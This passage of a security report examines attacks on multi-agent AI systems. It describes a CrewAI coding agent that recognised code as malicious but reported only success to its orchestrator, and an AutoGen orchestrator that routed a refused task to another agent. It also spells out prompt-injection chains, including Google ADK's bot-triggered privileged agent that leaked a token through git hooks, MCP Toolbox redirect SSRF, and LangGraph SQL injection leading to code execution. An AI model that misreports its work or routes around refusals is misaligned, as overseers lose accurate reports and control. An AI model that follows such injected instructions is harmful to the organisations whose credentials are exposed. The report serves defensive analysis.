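One explanation is that models trust other agents too much. In a simulation by Wang and Mannby, five models repeated a corrupted sub-agent's wrong answer in 751 of 757 trials, though they almost never made an error when working alone. Status may also play a role. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents cast as lower in status were more likely to comply when a higher-status agent made an unsafe request. A sub-agent taking orders from an orchestrator is in a similar position, although the requests in that experiment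 were for unsafe text, not actions.

But models don't seem to trust every message from an agent equally. When Wang and Mannby gave models the same forged report, the models accepted it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it arrived as the result of work they had delegated, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a peer. Models may trust a report more because they requested it, just as they rely on the result of a database query.

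Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, found that attacks on a six-agent system succeeded 43% of the time through documents and other tool results, 31% through messages between agents, and 19% through user requests. Lupinacci and colleagues found a different order, with peers the most effective route and documents the least. The experiments used different models and attacks, so there isn't yet a reliable ranking of the three routes.

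Some of the effect may not depend on a second agent. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refuse fewer harmful requests once they have tools, and fewer still when instructed to use them. This can't fully explain the difference between users and peers in Lupinacci and colleagues' experiment, because the agent could run commands in both cases. But it suggests that telling the second agent to complete operations could have made it less likely to refuse, whoever was asking.

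#### The report leaves out where a claim came from

A sub-agent usually sends back a summary, which may omit the details that would have made the orchestrator suspicious. In Wang and Mannby's test with five forged documents, Opus 5 noticed the forgery's missing provenance in all 180 trials when it read the files itself. Haiku 4.5 mentioned the problem in only 96 of its 180 reports.

When the report left the problem out, Opus 5 accepted the false answer in 54 of 84 cases (64%). When the report included it, Opus 5 did so in 21 of 96 cases (22%). The omission seems to matter, but it doesn't explain every error. The orchestrator took about half as many steps when it delegated, so it may have stopped checking the original files. In the test with a single forged note, whether the report mentioned the missing provenance made no statistically significant difference.

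Nobody controlled which details the sub-agent included, so these comparisons can't prove cause and effect. Wang and Mannby suggest an experiment that would force or forbid one check of the original record while keeping the delegation the same, but they haven't run it.

Summarising can't explain why Triedman and colleagues' attack worked, because the false error message could reach the orchestrator word for word. The orchestrator instead had no information showing that a stranger had written the message. The framework could provide this by marking all text from files as untrusted, though a model may still follow instructions in marked text.

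#### A refusal looks like an error

When one approach fails, an orchestrator tries another. This is useful when a website is down, but it can also lead the orchestrator to give another agent a task that the first one refused. In one of Triedman and colleagues' AutoGen runs, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it.

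In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported only success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator, which received no warning, then instructed the agent to run the code. Triedman and colleagues describe these as individual cases and don't report how often they occurred.

*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) includes a very small test of repetition in an A2A system. A prompt asking for secret information failed in all five trials, but succeeded in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times. An attacker could also repeat a prompt to a single agent, but an orchestrator that retries automatically could do the repeating for the attacker.

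A2A already lets an agent distinguish the two situations by ending a task as "rejected" instead of "failed". An orchestrator could have a fixed rule to send rejected tasks to a person and never to another agent. The agent would have to use the label correctly, which the CrewAI coding agent probably wouldn't have done.

Dividing work among agents can also leave none of them responsible for safety. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked a GPT-5.6 Sol orchestrator to save a rule that skipped permission checks. A sub-agent assigned to verify the rule checked its wording and position in the file, but not its effect on security. The user later requested a protected system file, but the orchestrator didn't read it, so the attack still failed.

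All these explanations involve someone trying to misuse the agents, but the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that agents can also coordinate without an outside attacker.

### Protecting the orchestrator

Paul and Nandy tested four defences on their six-agent system, which analyses financial documents. An orchestrator divides the work among agents that retrieve documents, run calculations, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. The researchers tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 prompts each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They reported the highest attack success rate among these three models, which are all fairly old.

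| Protection | Attacks through user input | Attacks through tool results | Attacks through messages between agents | Attacks on the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions in the prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Plus signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Plus filters around each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Plus restricted tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
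| Plus traffic monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four together | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Traffic monitoring did the most to protect the orchestrator's coordination. The developer maps which agents may send messages to which others, and in what order. A separate monitor flags unusual traffic, such as compliance work going to the agent that runs calculations. It is meant to catch attacks that send tasks to the wrong agent, corrupt the combined result or prevent a job from ending.

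This suits a system that processes every document the same way. The general assistants in Triedman and colleagues' study would be harder to monitor, because a legitimate request may well require one agent to download a file and another to run it. The monitor would have to check the agents' actions against the user's request, which in this case was only to see the file's contents.

The result for signed messages is harder to believe, because an agent manipulated by a document still signs its output. Paul and Nandy also attach a record of which agents contributed to each message, which might help, but they don't explain how it would reveal a bad instruction from an approved agent.

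The 2.8% average for the four message attacks is also inconsistent with the other figures. One of the four floods an agent with text until its original instructions no longer fit in its input. This attack succeeded 28% of the time, and Paul and Nandy don't list it among those that signing prevents. If signing had no effect on it and stopped the other three completely, the average would be 7%.

Paul and Nandy report that using all four defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The combined figures in their table average about 3.2%, which is another small unexplained difference. The defences added 225 milliseconds (4.7%) to a job that took 4.8 seconds, and the filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. The researchers refined their prompts to get past the safety instructions and then used the same set throughout, so an attacker who knew about the defences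 might do better.

### When splitting the work is safer

No model yet recognises every malicious instruction, which is the main reason to keep the agent that reads suppliers' documents separate from the one that makes payments. This protection doesn't depend on how well the reading agent resists the attack.

Paul and Nandy's system restricts tools in this way. Each agent has credentials only for its own job. The retrieval agent can search documents but can't run code, and the code agent can run calculations in an isolated environment but can't open the compliance database. A gateway outside the models enforces these limits, so manipulating a model doesn't change which tools it can use.

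The gateway blocked every attempt to use a forbidden tool. It did much less to stop agents from being fooled, as the table shows. Attacks through tool results fell only from 43% to 34%, and attacks through messages between agents didn't fall at all. An agent can still do harm with the tools it needs for its job or pass a false result to the next agent.

Paul and Nandy say this defence adds no overhead while the system runs, because someone sets the permissions before it starts. They don't measure the staff time needed to set those permissions or how often a legitimate job fails because an agent lacks a tool. Those are likely to be the main drawbacks for a company whose agents do varied work.

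Lupinacci and colleagues also found a case where splitting the work between agents stopped an attack. They replaced the tool that runs any command with one meant only to check whether another computer is reachable, using the standard program ping. The tool was badly written, so an attacker could add a second command after the computer's address. With all three models they tried, a single agent passed on the whole text and ran the attacker's command. When one agent had to ask another to do the check, the second agent took only the address and left out the attacker's command.

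All three models carried out the attack even with two agents when the test used a different program, find, which searches for files but can also run commands on the results. In the first test, the second agent had protected the system by ignoring text that its job didn't require. It couldn't do that with find because the dangerous option is a normal feature of the program.

#### Limiting what one agent can ask of another

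The systems that Triedman and colleagues attacked already divided some work between agents. In AutoGen, one agent read files and another ran code. This didn't help, because the orchestrator could send a request from the file-reading agent's report straight to the agent that ran code.

The manufacturer could avoid this with a fixed set of fields, like the one the supplier could impose on a credit bureau. Its reading agent would send the paying agent only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. Ordinary software would check that the invoice matches an approved order and take the bank account from the manufacturer's own records. The reading agent could still send a wrong amount, but the check against the order should catch it.

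Using the weakest available model for the reading agent to save money would be a mistake, even though the agent can't make payments. Wang and Mannby's results suggest that such a model would miss more forged documents. Restricting the agent's access doesn't correct false information that fits the permitted fields, so if the agent wrongly reports that a supplier is reliable, the company may still approve the wrong order.

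A single agent could use the same payment software and get much of the same protection against theft. The remaining advantage of two agents is that the supplier's text never reaches the model that requests payments.

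## From a public-facing agent to a privileged one: Google and others

Google's developers had also separated the agents that read strangers' text from the agents with more power. The code for the Agent Development Kit (ADK), the orchestration framework behind Unit 42's demonstrations, is in a public GitHub repository. Anyone can open an issue there, usually to report a bug, or a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. In early June 2026, one group of agents read and commented on these submissions. Another group could review changes or write code, and Google intended only trusted people to start those agents.

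A stranger could still start it through the first group. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two versions of this attack, which the company Pillar Security reported to Google.

### The account that both groups trusted

In the first version, the public agent sorted pull requests. It had limited permissions to read, label and comment on them, but it posted its comments from adk-bot, an ordinary user account with collaborator status, which GitHub gives to people invited by a repository's owners. The privileged agents ran on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, and started when a collaborator or another trusted user wrote a comment beginning with a certain tag. So anyone who could get the public agent to begin a comment with that tag could start a privileged agent and write its instructions.

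Lisichkin tried this in Pillar's laboratory on a copy of the setup. The first attempts failed because the model's instructions were to apply the project's rules for contributors. Lisichkin then wrote a pull request that followed those rules and presented the tagged comment as a routine step in them. The public agent posted the comment, and the privileged agent started and listed its tools. Another researcher had already made the live agent in Google's repository repeat a harmless marker, so at least the injection also worked outside the laboratory.

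The privileged agent had a token that could edit comments and manage pull requests but couldn't change the code, so Lisichkin planned to fake the approval of a malicious pull request. The agent would edit a team member's comment to look like a request for an automated review, post an approval under the name of GitHub's own bot, and withdraw the request for a human review. A project maintainer would then see what looked like a finished review and might accept the code.

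Google declined to pay a bounty for this report. Its panel pointed out that a maintainer would still have to merge the malicious code, and that it doesn't reward reports that depend on social engineering (deceiving a person). Google publicly credited the finding and tightened the repository's security. The refusal followed the reward programme's rules and doesn't mean that Google considered the setup safe. Its reasoning also relies heavily on the maintainer's review, which would be based partly on comments and approvals that the attacker had forged.

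### From a bug report to Google's credentials

Over the weekend after the discovery, Google added two more agents to the repository. One analysed new issues and posted comments as adk-bot. The other wrote code to fix an issue when an owner, member or collaborator posted a certain command. The pair had the same weakness, and the second agent held much more valuable credentials.

| Step | Who decided the content? | Whose authority did it carry? |
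|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens an issue containing a hidden instruction | The stranger | The stranger's own, with no special rights |
| The analysis agent reads the issue and posts the command | The stranger, through the model | adk-bot's, as a collaborator |
| The gate checks the author of the comment and starts the fixing agent | Google's developers, who wrote the rule | adk-bot's, as a collaborator |
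| The fixing agent reads the issue and runs the stranger's code | The stranger, through the model | adk-bot's access token, a Google API key and a Google Cloud credential |

An outsider doesn't need a stolen password to get this far. *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that the access control checked which account had posted the command, but not whether an outsider had manipulated that account.

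In this case, ordinary code made the decision by checking the account, so the result didn't depend on one model accepting the other's output, unlike in the laboratory experiments on peer agents. The two agents communicated through comments on a website rather than A2A, and the developers may never have thought of those comments as messages between agents.

Google had tried to limit the fixing agent to two programs, git and GitHub's command-line tool, and a filter rejected the punctuation that joins commands. But git can start other programs, for instance through hooks, which are scripts that it runs at set moments. The filter also didn't cover the agent's tool for writing files. The agent could therefore write a script and have git run it, without using a forbidden command. Pillar showed that an attacker could use this method to run code on the machine running the job and send adk-bot's access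 token to an outside server.

It is less clear what an attacker could have done with the credentials. Lisichkin found no public evidence that the token could push code directly into the main version of ADK, although the post's timeline calls the token "broadly scoped". Google told Pillar that the cloud credential gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, in a project used only for managing GitHub. It also said that code went through another internal import and review before reaching its codebase. Those steps would make it harder to slip malicious code into ADK, but they wouldn't protect the credentials.

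Google fixed the problem by deleting the two new workflows and a third that analysed pull requests. The patch is dated June 9, four days after Pillar's second report, and The Hacker News confirmed in August that the files were gone. Google explained in the commit that the workflows processed untrusted content with broad repository credentials. Google refused to pay a bounty for the fake approvals, but had not yet decided on a reward for the second report when Pillar published on August 3. RBC-Ukraine's summary mentions only the refusal.

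#### Was it a real attack?

Pillar calls this the first practical, real-world case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. Google did run both pairs of agents in a repository that many developers depend on, but Lisichkin tested the first version of the attack on a copy, and The Hacker News was still waiting for Pillar to say where it had tested the second. Nobody has shown that a criminal used either attack or that a harmful version of ADK reached users. The flaw was in the repository's automation, so developers who had installed ADK didn't have it on their own machines.

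Other people had also attempted injections across the repository, and Lisichkin sent Google a log of these attempts along with the second report.

#### What if Google had used one agent?

If a single agent had read every new issue and also held the credentials, a stranger would have needed only one successful injection. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes a similar case with another Google tool, in which an instruction in a public GitHub issue led to Editor access on a Google Cloud project. The researchers used a leaked credentials file and a faulty list of permitted tools, and didn't need a second agent.

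A single agent that only maintainers could start would have been safer than either arrangement, but maintainers would have had to read each new issue before deciding whether to call it. Google's two-agent design could have saved them that work with little added risk, but the shared account let the public agent start the privileged one, which the design reserved for trusted people.

### Protocol pivoting

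Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, claims that similar attacks are possible in many organisations. On October 7, 2026, Infobae, a news site, reported that Mohiuddin had found MCP-related flaws over five months at organisations including JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7 and Weaviate. Mohiuddin calls the technique protocol pivoting. The attacker gets in through one system, then uses the trust between protocols to reach another that was not exposed to outsiders.

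In the bracket purchase, an instruction in a supplier's PDF might reach the manufacturer's reading agent through an MCP tool. That agent might pass it to the paying agent over A2A as an ordinary task, and the paying agent might carry it out because the request came from a fellow agent. A Russian-language report, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, adds that the receiving agent might have refused the same command if the attacker had sent it directly.

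The best-documented of these findings is a flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, an MCP server that connects agents to databases and web services. The flaw allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request that the attacker couldn't send directly. A2ASecBench's request forgery attack did this through a remote agent, while the Toolbox's weakness was in the ordinary code that fetches web pages.

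Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent uses the Toolbox to look up parts on a catalogue website. The developers have fixed the site's name, and the agent fills in only the path, the part of a web address that comes after the name. The attack could go like this:

1. The attacker hides an instruction in a document, and the agent passes a specially written path to the Toolbox.
2. The Toolbox does some basic checks on the path and requests the page from the catalogue site.
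3. The path leads to a page that forwards visitors elsewhere. The site replies with a redirect, a standard message telling the visitor to go to another address, in this case a server inside the manufacturer's network.
4. The Toolbox follows the redirect without checking where it leads.
5. The internal server answers, because it accepts requests from machines on its own network.

The Toolbox is the confused deputy here. What it has, and the attacker lacks, is a place inside the network.

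MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public list of known vulnerabilities, credits Mohiuddin with the discovery. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. The entry lists "an attacker or a malicious data-driven prompt" as possible sources of the harmful path, and rates the attack as needing no login or user action. So the attacker might not need to manipulate any agent, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the attack depends on one agent trusting another.

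Google assigned the severity score of 8.0 itself. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, showed no independent assessment when it was published in late July. The score also takes into account that Google knew of no reported exploitation, which can only lower it.

Google fixed the flaw by adding lists of permitted address ranges and blocking unsafe ones, according to the Russian report. The program has to check every address before contacting it, because in this attack the first address is harmless and the dangerous one arrives later, in the reply. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026) describes a separate, simpler flaw in the same Toolbox, scored 8.4, in which a tool for fetching health records accepted a complete web address from its client without checking it. Google's developers could have blocked a forged address there as soon as it arrived.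 The entry does not connect this flaw to Mohiuddin's work.

The flaw at Rapid7, which sells security software, had a CVSS score of only 2.7, and the company fixed it in September. Neither Infobae nor the Russian report explains how it worked. "Protocol pivoting" flaws vary in severity, as the difference in scores shows, so a company shouldn't assume that its own flaw is serious just because it has the same name as Google's. But a CVSS score rates one flaw in one product, so it doesn't measure how much damage an attacker could do by starting with a minor flaw and combining it with a trusting agent elsewhere.

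#### What have the organisations confirmed?

The Russian report lists six organisations, but the public evidence about them is very uneven.

| Organisation | Public evidence | What rests on Mohiuddin's account |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A vulnerability entry with a description, affected versions, a score and credit to Mohiuddin | That an instruction passed from one agent to another |
| Rapid7 | Press reports of a 2.7 score and a fix | How the attack worked and whether it involved a second agent |
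| JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, France's interministerial digital service, the US federal government | Press reports that name them | What the flaws were, how serious they were and how the attack worked |

Google's entry confirms a fairly serious flaw in one MCP server. It doesn't mention A2A, a second agent or any trust between agents. Mohiuddin may well have demonstrated a longer attack that used this flaw as one step, since vulnerability entries normally describe a single fault, not the wider attack. But the entry doesn't show that Google considers protocol pivoting a new kind of attack.

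### A new kind of attack, or prompt injection again?

Markus Vervier, a researcher at the security company X41 D-Sec, disagrees with Mohiuddin and regards protocol pivoting as a form of prompt injection. Even if they disagree only about the name, the name influences where people look for a fix. Someone who hears "prompt injection" will probably try to make the model more resistant, while someone who hears "protocol pivoting" will look at the connections between systems.

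Checking which repairs would have stopped the attacks is one way to test the two views. The table leaves out the Rapid7 flaw because its mechanism isn't public.

| Repair | Google's ADK repository | Google's MCP Toolbox |
|---|---|---|
| Check every web address before contacting it | No effect | Stops the attack |
| Give each bot its own account with its own rights | Stops a stranger from starting the privileged agent | No effect |
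| Check where an instruction came from | Stops a stranger from starting the privileged agent | Helps only if the instruction came through an agent |

Neither of the first two repairs would have worked in the other case. Address checks wouldn't have protected the ADK repository, where the harmful step was a comment on the same website. Separate accounts wouldn't have protected the Toolbox, because the internal server trusted the network rather than an account. Treating the two cases as one kind of attack, under any name, therefore isn't very useful.

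Separate identities, which NIST also recommends, would have worked in the ADK case only if the public bot's new account had not been a collaborator. Even then, a maintainer who started the fixing agent on a stranger's issue could have triggered the hidden instruction by accident, because the agent read the whole issue and every comment on it. Pillar therefore also recommends narrower tools and tokens, and a form of approval that untrusted text can't produce. One example would be a button that only a logged-in maintainer can press.

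Checking where an instruction came from is the only repair that could help in both cases. In the ADK repository, the software could have recorded that the analysis agent had just read a stranger's text, then refused to treat the agent's next comment as a command. This check must run outside the model, because a fooled model may give a false account of why it is acting. Blocking everything that began with outside text would be too strict for many companies. The supplier's quoting agent exists to act on requests from strangers, so its developers would need to limit what those requests can cause rather than reject them all.

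For the Toolbox, the same check would catch a path that came from a hostile document, but it would not stop an attacker who could contact the Toolbox directly. The web address check covers both routes, and programmers have used checks of this kind for many years.

The wider evidence on MCP servers also suggests that many of their flaws are of familiar kinds. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* reports vulnerabilities in three widely used projects, found in a review of about 300 official MCP servers. They included missing login checks and database commands built from unchecked input, and one scored the maximum of 10.0 for severity. A model may deliver the harmful input, but the fixes are much the same as they would be without one.

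#### Where Vervier's view falls short

Vervier's description fits the start of the ADK attack. The rest of the attack depended on the public agent following the stranger's instruction. But a more resistant model would not have been a dependable fix, since a rewritten pull request succeeded after Lisichkin's first attempts failed.

Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, traces attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to faults in the software around the model. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism". The software approved a command because it looked safe, then published the output by default. Either decision could be reasonable on its own, but together they leaked secrets. Anthropic fixed each problem that Meged reported, but Meged kept finding other attacks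 that worked.

This is also the most convincing explanation of the ADK case. It was reasonable to let a public agent comment on issues, and to let collaborators start a privileged agent. The danger came from making the public agent a collaborator. Better resistance to prompt injection would have made the attack less likely to work, but changing the public agent's account rights would have blocked this route however the injected prompt was worded.

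Lisichkin goes too far in the other direction by claiming that such attacks could not have existed before agents. An ordinary bot that copied each issue's title into a comment might also have started the privileged job, if its account had the same permissions and someone wrote the right title. This would be the old confused deputy problem. A language model adds flexibility, because the attacker can ask it to write almost any comment, and the developers can't list in advance everything it might write.

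The strongest argument for treating these attacks separately is that an instruction passed from one agent to another can be carried out with tools the first agent lacks. *Agent-to-Agent Worm Propagation in MCP-Based AI Systems*, a poster by Yildirim and Kultekin at the hacking conference DEF CON, proposes a two-step model. One agent reads a poisoned tool description and writes text into a shared channel, such as a Slack conversation. Another agent later reads the channel as part of its normal work and may act on the text with its own tools. Separate accounts alone wouldn't prevent this, because the second agent has a legitimate reason to read the channel. The company would have to track where the text came from or restrict what the second agent can do after reading it.

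This kind of attack doesn't strictly require two agents. Help Net Security describes a similar weakness in OpenAI's Codex when a job runs in several stages that share a workspace. One stage writes files, and the next treats them as trusted context. An attacker who influences the first stage can reach the second through the saved files, even if the same model runs both.

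## LangGraph: when saved state becomes a way in

Orchestration frameworks also save files that later steps trust. LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, saves a checkpoint at each step of a workflow, usually in a database.

If the manufacturer's workflow collects bracket quotes on Monday, it can wait until Thursday for a manager's approval, or resume after a server crash, without asking every supplier for a new quote. Checkpoints also let a user return to the step before a mistake, such as the purchasing agent comparing prices for the wrong size of bracket.

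*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), a technical report from the security company Check Point, shows what LangGraph stores when it uses SQLite, a small database kept in a single file. Each row has a label for the conversation, an identifier for the checkpoint, and the identifier of the previous checkpoint, so that LangGraph can go back to it. A metadata column records details such as the user's name and the step number. Another column holds the state in binary form, which can include messages, tool results and anything else the workflow needs later.

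The framework can read and write these rows, and so can anyone whose server account has permission to open and change the database file. Users normally see their history only through the application. But the state includes their messages and text from suppliers' documents, so people without database access still influence what it contains. Check Point also warns that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in login, so developers have to put one in front of it.

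### From a search box to running code

Serialization turns an object in a running program into bytes that the program can store, and deserialization turns the bytes back into an object. For example, a program might represent a delivery date of November 12, 2026 as an object that can calculate how many days are left. To save the object, the program writes instructions for making a date from the numbers 2026, 11 and 12. To load it, the program follows those instructions and calls the function that makes dates.

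This is harmless if recipes can only create dates and other simple objects. LangGraph saved its state in a compact format called msgpack, with an extension that let a recipe name any function in any available Python module and give it one input. The loading code called that function without checking what it was. Some Python functions run operating system commands, so an attacker could use a false recipe to run a command of their choice on the server. This flaw is CVE-2026-28277.

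The attacker still needs to get a false recipe loaded, and another flaw, CVE-2025-67644, made that possible. LangGraph's history function accepts a filter, such as "user_id equals alice". LangGraph passed the value, "alice", to the database separately from the query, so the database could only treat it as data. But it pasted the field name, "user_id", directly into the query, so someone who controlled the field name could rewrite part of the query. This is known as SQL injection.

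Porat combined the two flaws like this:

1. An application lets users search their past workflows and passes their filter to LangGraph's history function.
2. The attacker sends a field name that contains a piece of database language.
3. The database runs it as part of the query and adds a row that the attacker made up to the results.
4. LangGraph treats the row as a saved checkpoint and deserializes it.
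5. The server runs the function named in the recipe.

The false checkpoint exists only in the results of one query and is never stored, so an administrator who inspected the table afterwards would find nothing unusual.

GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026), LangChain's own advisory, says an attacker must first be able to change stored checkpoints, which would usually be a serious incident already. It also reports no known practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. But Porat's attack doesn't need write access, and Check Point had reported both flaws to LangChain on the same day in November 2025. LangChain's statement is reasonable for customers who had installed the December fix for the SQL injection, but not for a team that still ran the old SQLite package and let users write their own filters.

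Check Point says an attacker who took over the server could get the agent's API keys, its past conversations, data such as customer records from connected systems, and a foothold in the internal network. This is plausible because an agent's server needs keys for the tools it uses. In the manufacturer's case, the attacker could read its negotiations with every supplier.

### Who was at risk, and is updating enough?

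The attack works only against applications that self-host LangGraph, use its SQLite checkpointer, and let users control the filter's field names. Check Point emphasises LangGraph's roughly 50 million downloads a month, but that figure doesn't show how many applications meet all three conditions. The share is probably small, because developers often use SQLite for prototypes and a larger database for busy services. An application that limited users to a fixed list of search fields would have been safe from this attack even without the patch.

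LangChain's managed service, LangSmith Deployment, uses PostgreSQL and wasn't vulnerable to this attack. Porat found smaller weaknesses in the PostgreSQL checkpointer, which inserted numbers such as the maximum number of results into queries without checking them. LangChain worked with Check Point to fix those too.

| Flaw | Type | CVSS score | Fixed in | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 | SQL injection in the SQLite checkpointer | 7.3 | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 | December 10, 2025 |
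| CVE-2026-27022 | Query injection in the Redis checkpointer | 6.5 | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 | February 20, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | Unsafe deserialization of checkpoints | 6.8 | langgraph 1.0.10 | March 5, 2026 |

Porat's timeline credits the last fix to a different package, langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1, so a careful team would check both version numbers.

Check Point calls the combined attack critical, though no single flaw scored above 7.3. The scores rate each flaw separately and are based on conditions that don't fit Porat's attack. The 7.3 in GitHub's *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025) is based on an attacker with local access, but an application on the public internet could expose the same flaw to any customer. The 6.8 in GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) is based on an attacker who already has high privileges.

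The Redis flaw probably does not lead to code execution. Check Point's summary for general readers says the attack works with either SQLite or Redis, another kind of database, but Porat's technical report describes the Redis flaw only as a parallel problem. NVD's *CVE-2026-27022 Detail* (2026) places the flaw in LangGraph's JavaScript package, while the code Porat exploited to run commands is in Python. NVD says the flaw could let someone get around access controls. OpenCVE's *RediSearch Query Injection in @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis* (2026) gives it a score that reflects a serious loss of confidentiality but no ability to alter data. A Redis user's main worry should therefore be that one customer could read another's saved state.

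Updating doesn't fully remove the msgpack flaw either. By default, the new version still loads object types it doesn't recognise and only logs a warning. To block them, the developer has to turn on strict mode, which loads only a built-in list of safe types and those the workflow declares. LangChain recommends strict mode for live systems "if feasible", presumably because it could stop a workflow from loading its own unusual data. Some storage add-ons don't support the list, in which case LangGraph may skip the check. Check Point therefore overstates the fix when it says the update resolves the issue, although the SQL injection fix does stop the attack Porat described.

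LangGraph has had similar flaws elsewhere. About three weeks before Check Point reported the checkpointer flaw, GitLab's *CVE-2025-64104* (2025) described SQL injection in LangGraph's SQLite store, which is separate from the checkpointer. Porat also considered whether JSON checkpoints could be used to run code and concluded that they couldn't. A month later, PyPA's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in Python packages, described how unsafe loading of JSON checkpoints could let an attacker run code if they could alter the stored data.

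LangChain's advisory reported no real attacks using the msgpack flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded none in MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026). However, attackers have exploited flaws in Langflow, another orchestration framework.

### Eleven flaws in six frameworks

On August 5, 2026, Porat and Shahar Tal, Check Point's head of agentic security innovation, presented a wider set of findings at the Black Hat conference. Vaughan (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, gives the talk's title as "No Tools Required: Post-Injection Exploitation Across AI Agent Frameworks". The talk covered eleven flaws in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google ADK.

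Two accounts give enough detail to describe seven of them. *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) relies partly on a report in The Register, and Claroty's *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks* is an interview.

| Framework | Type of flaw | What triggers it | Is prompt injection needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (three flaws) | Two query injections and one unsafe deserialization | A crafted search filter, or a false checkpoint | No |
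| LangChain | Unsafe deserialization | The agent saves and reloads a specially worded tool call | Yes, though the request can look innocent |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Unsafe deserialization | A user returns to an earlier point in a session | Yes |
| CrewAI | Vulnerable PDF parser | The agent opens a hostile PDF | The model doesn't have to obey anything |
| Google ADK | Missing login check | A web request to a built-in development assistant | Apparently not |

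Callahan lists three more types of flaw without tying them to a framework. Server-side request forgery is the kind found in Google's MCP Toolbox. Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. A use-after-free error occurs when a program keeps using memory it has already released. This error is common in document parsers and may have been the flaw in CrewAI's parser. Neither account describes the AutoGen flaw.

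Only two of these seven attacks clearly start by fooling a model, although "post-injection" in the title suggests that they all do. CrewAI's developers wanted to extract the text from PDFs, and Tal thinks they didn't realise that the library they used also processes images, fonts and other contents. The parser would run before the model received any text, so training the model to ignore hidden instructions wouldn't help.

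In the LangChain case, the attacker asks the agent to call a tool with particular inputs. Tal says a prompt injection filter might not block this, because nothing in the request looks harmful. LangChain saves the call in the agent's memory, and when it reloads that memory, it creates a Python object of the attacker's choice. Tal says this could have affected any agent built on LangChain, whatever tools it had. That is a broad claim from a company that sells protection for agents, and the interview doesn't list the affected versions, which would let a reader check it.

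The Microsoft flaw is the clearest example of how saved state can carry an attack from one user to another. One user plants a payload through prompt injection, and the framework saves it in a checkpoint. When another user later returns to an earlier point in a session, the framework loads the checkpoint and runs the payload, which gives the attacker control of the server. If the application logs only who triggered the action, the log will identify the second user instead of the attacker.

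#### How the vendors responded

Microsoft fixed its flaw before the framework's general release and paid $10,000. Tal says Microsoft replaced its whole method of serialization, whereas fixing most of the other flaws only required adding a missing check or correcting a calculation.

Google at first refused to classify its case as a bug. The development assistant could run code and had no login by default, and the framework left it out of its list of available applications, so a developer might not have known it was there. Google's own command for deploying an agent to the cloud published the assistant too, which exposed API keys and cloud credentials. The missing login would arguably have mattered less if the tool had stayed on a developer's own machine. Google later released what Callahan calls a partial fix and paid $3,133.70.

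Callahan sees a "denial-before-fix" culture among vendors, but this case is the only evidence. LangChain fixed its SQL injection in three weeks, and Tal says all the vendors recognised the team's work.

Neither Microsoft nor Google issued a CVE. This matters less for Microsoft, because its framework wasn't yet generally available. Many companies use automated tools that warn them about known flaws in packages, but those tools rely on published advisories, so an ADK user who hasn't updated may get no warning. Tal made the same complaint about Cloudflare, where the same researchers found separate flaws.

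### State that misleads without running any code

Most of these attacks let the attacker run code on the server. Someone who can influence saved state may also do harm without running code.

| What the attacker puts in the state | What happens when it is loaded | What limits the damage | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe that names a dangerous function | The server runs the function | The server's access rights | Loading only approved types of object |
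| A forged tool request | The framework carries it out as if the model had asked | The agent's tools | Checking that the model really made the request |
| A false statement | A model reads it and may believe it | The agent's tools and the model's judgement | No complete fix |

To use a tool, a model writes a structured request with the tool's name and inputs, and the framework carries it out. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) reports that Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, the founders of the company Stealth, found frameworks that would also carry out a request the model had never made, if it appeared in the right place in the conversation history. In Google's ADK, the attacker had to control events in the saved session or submit a tool request as a user. Google fixed this in version 2.5.0.

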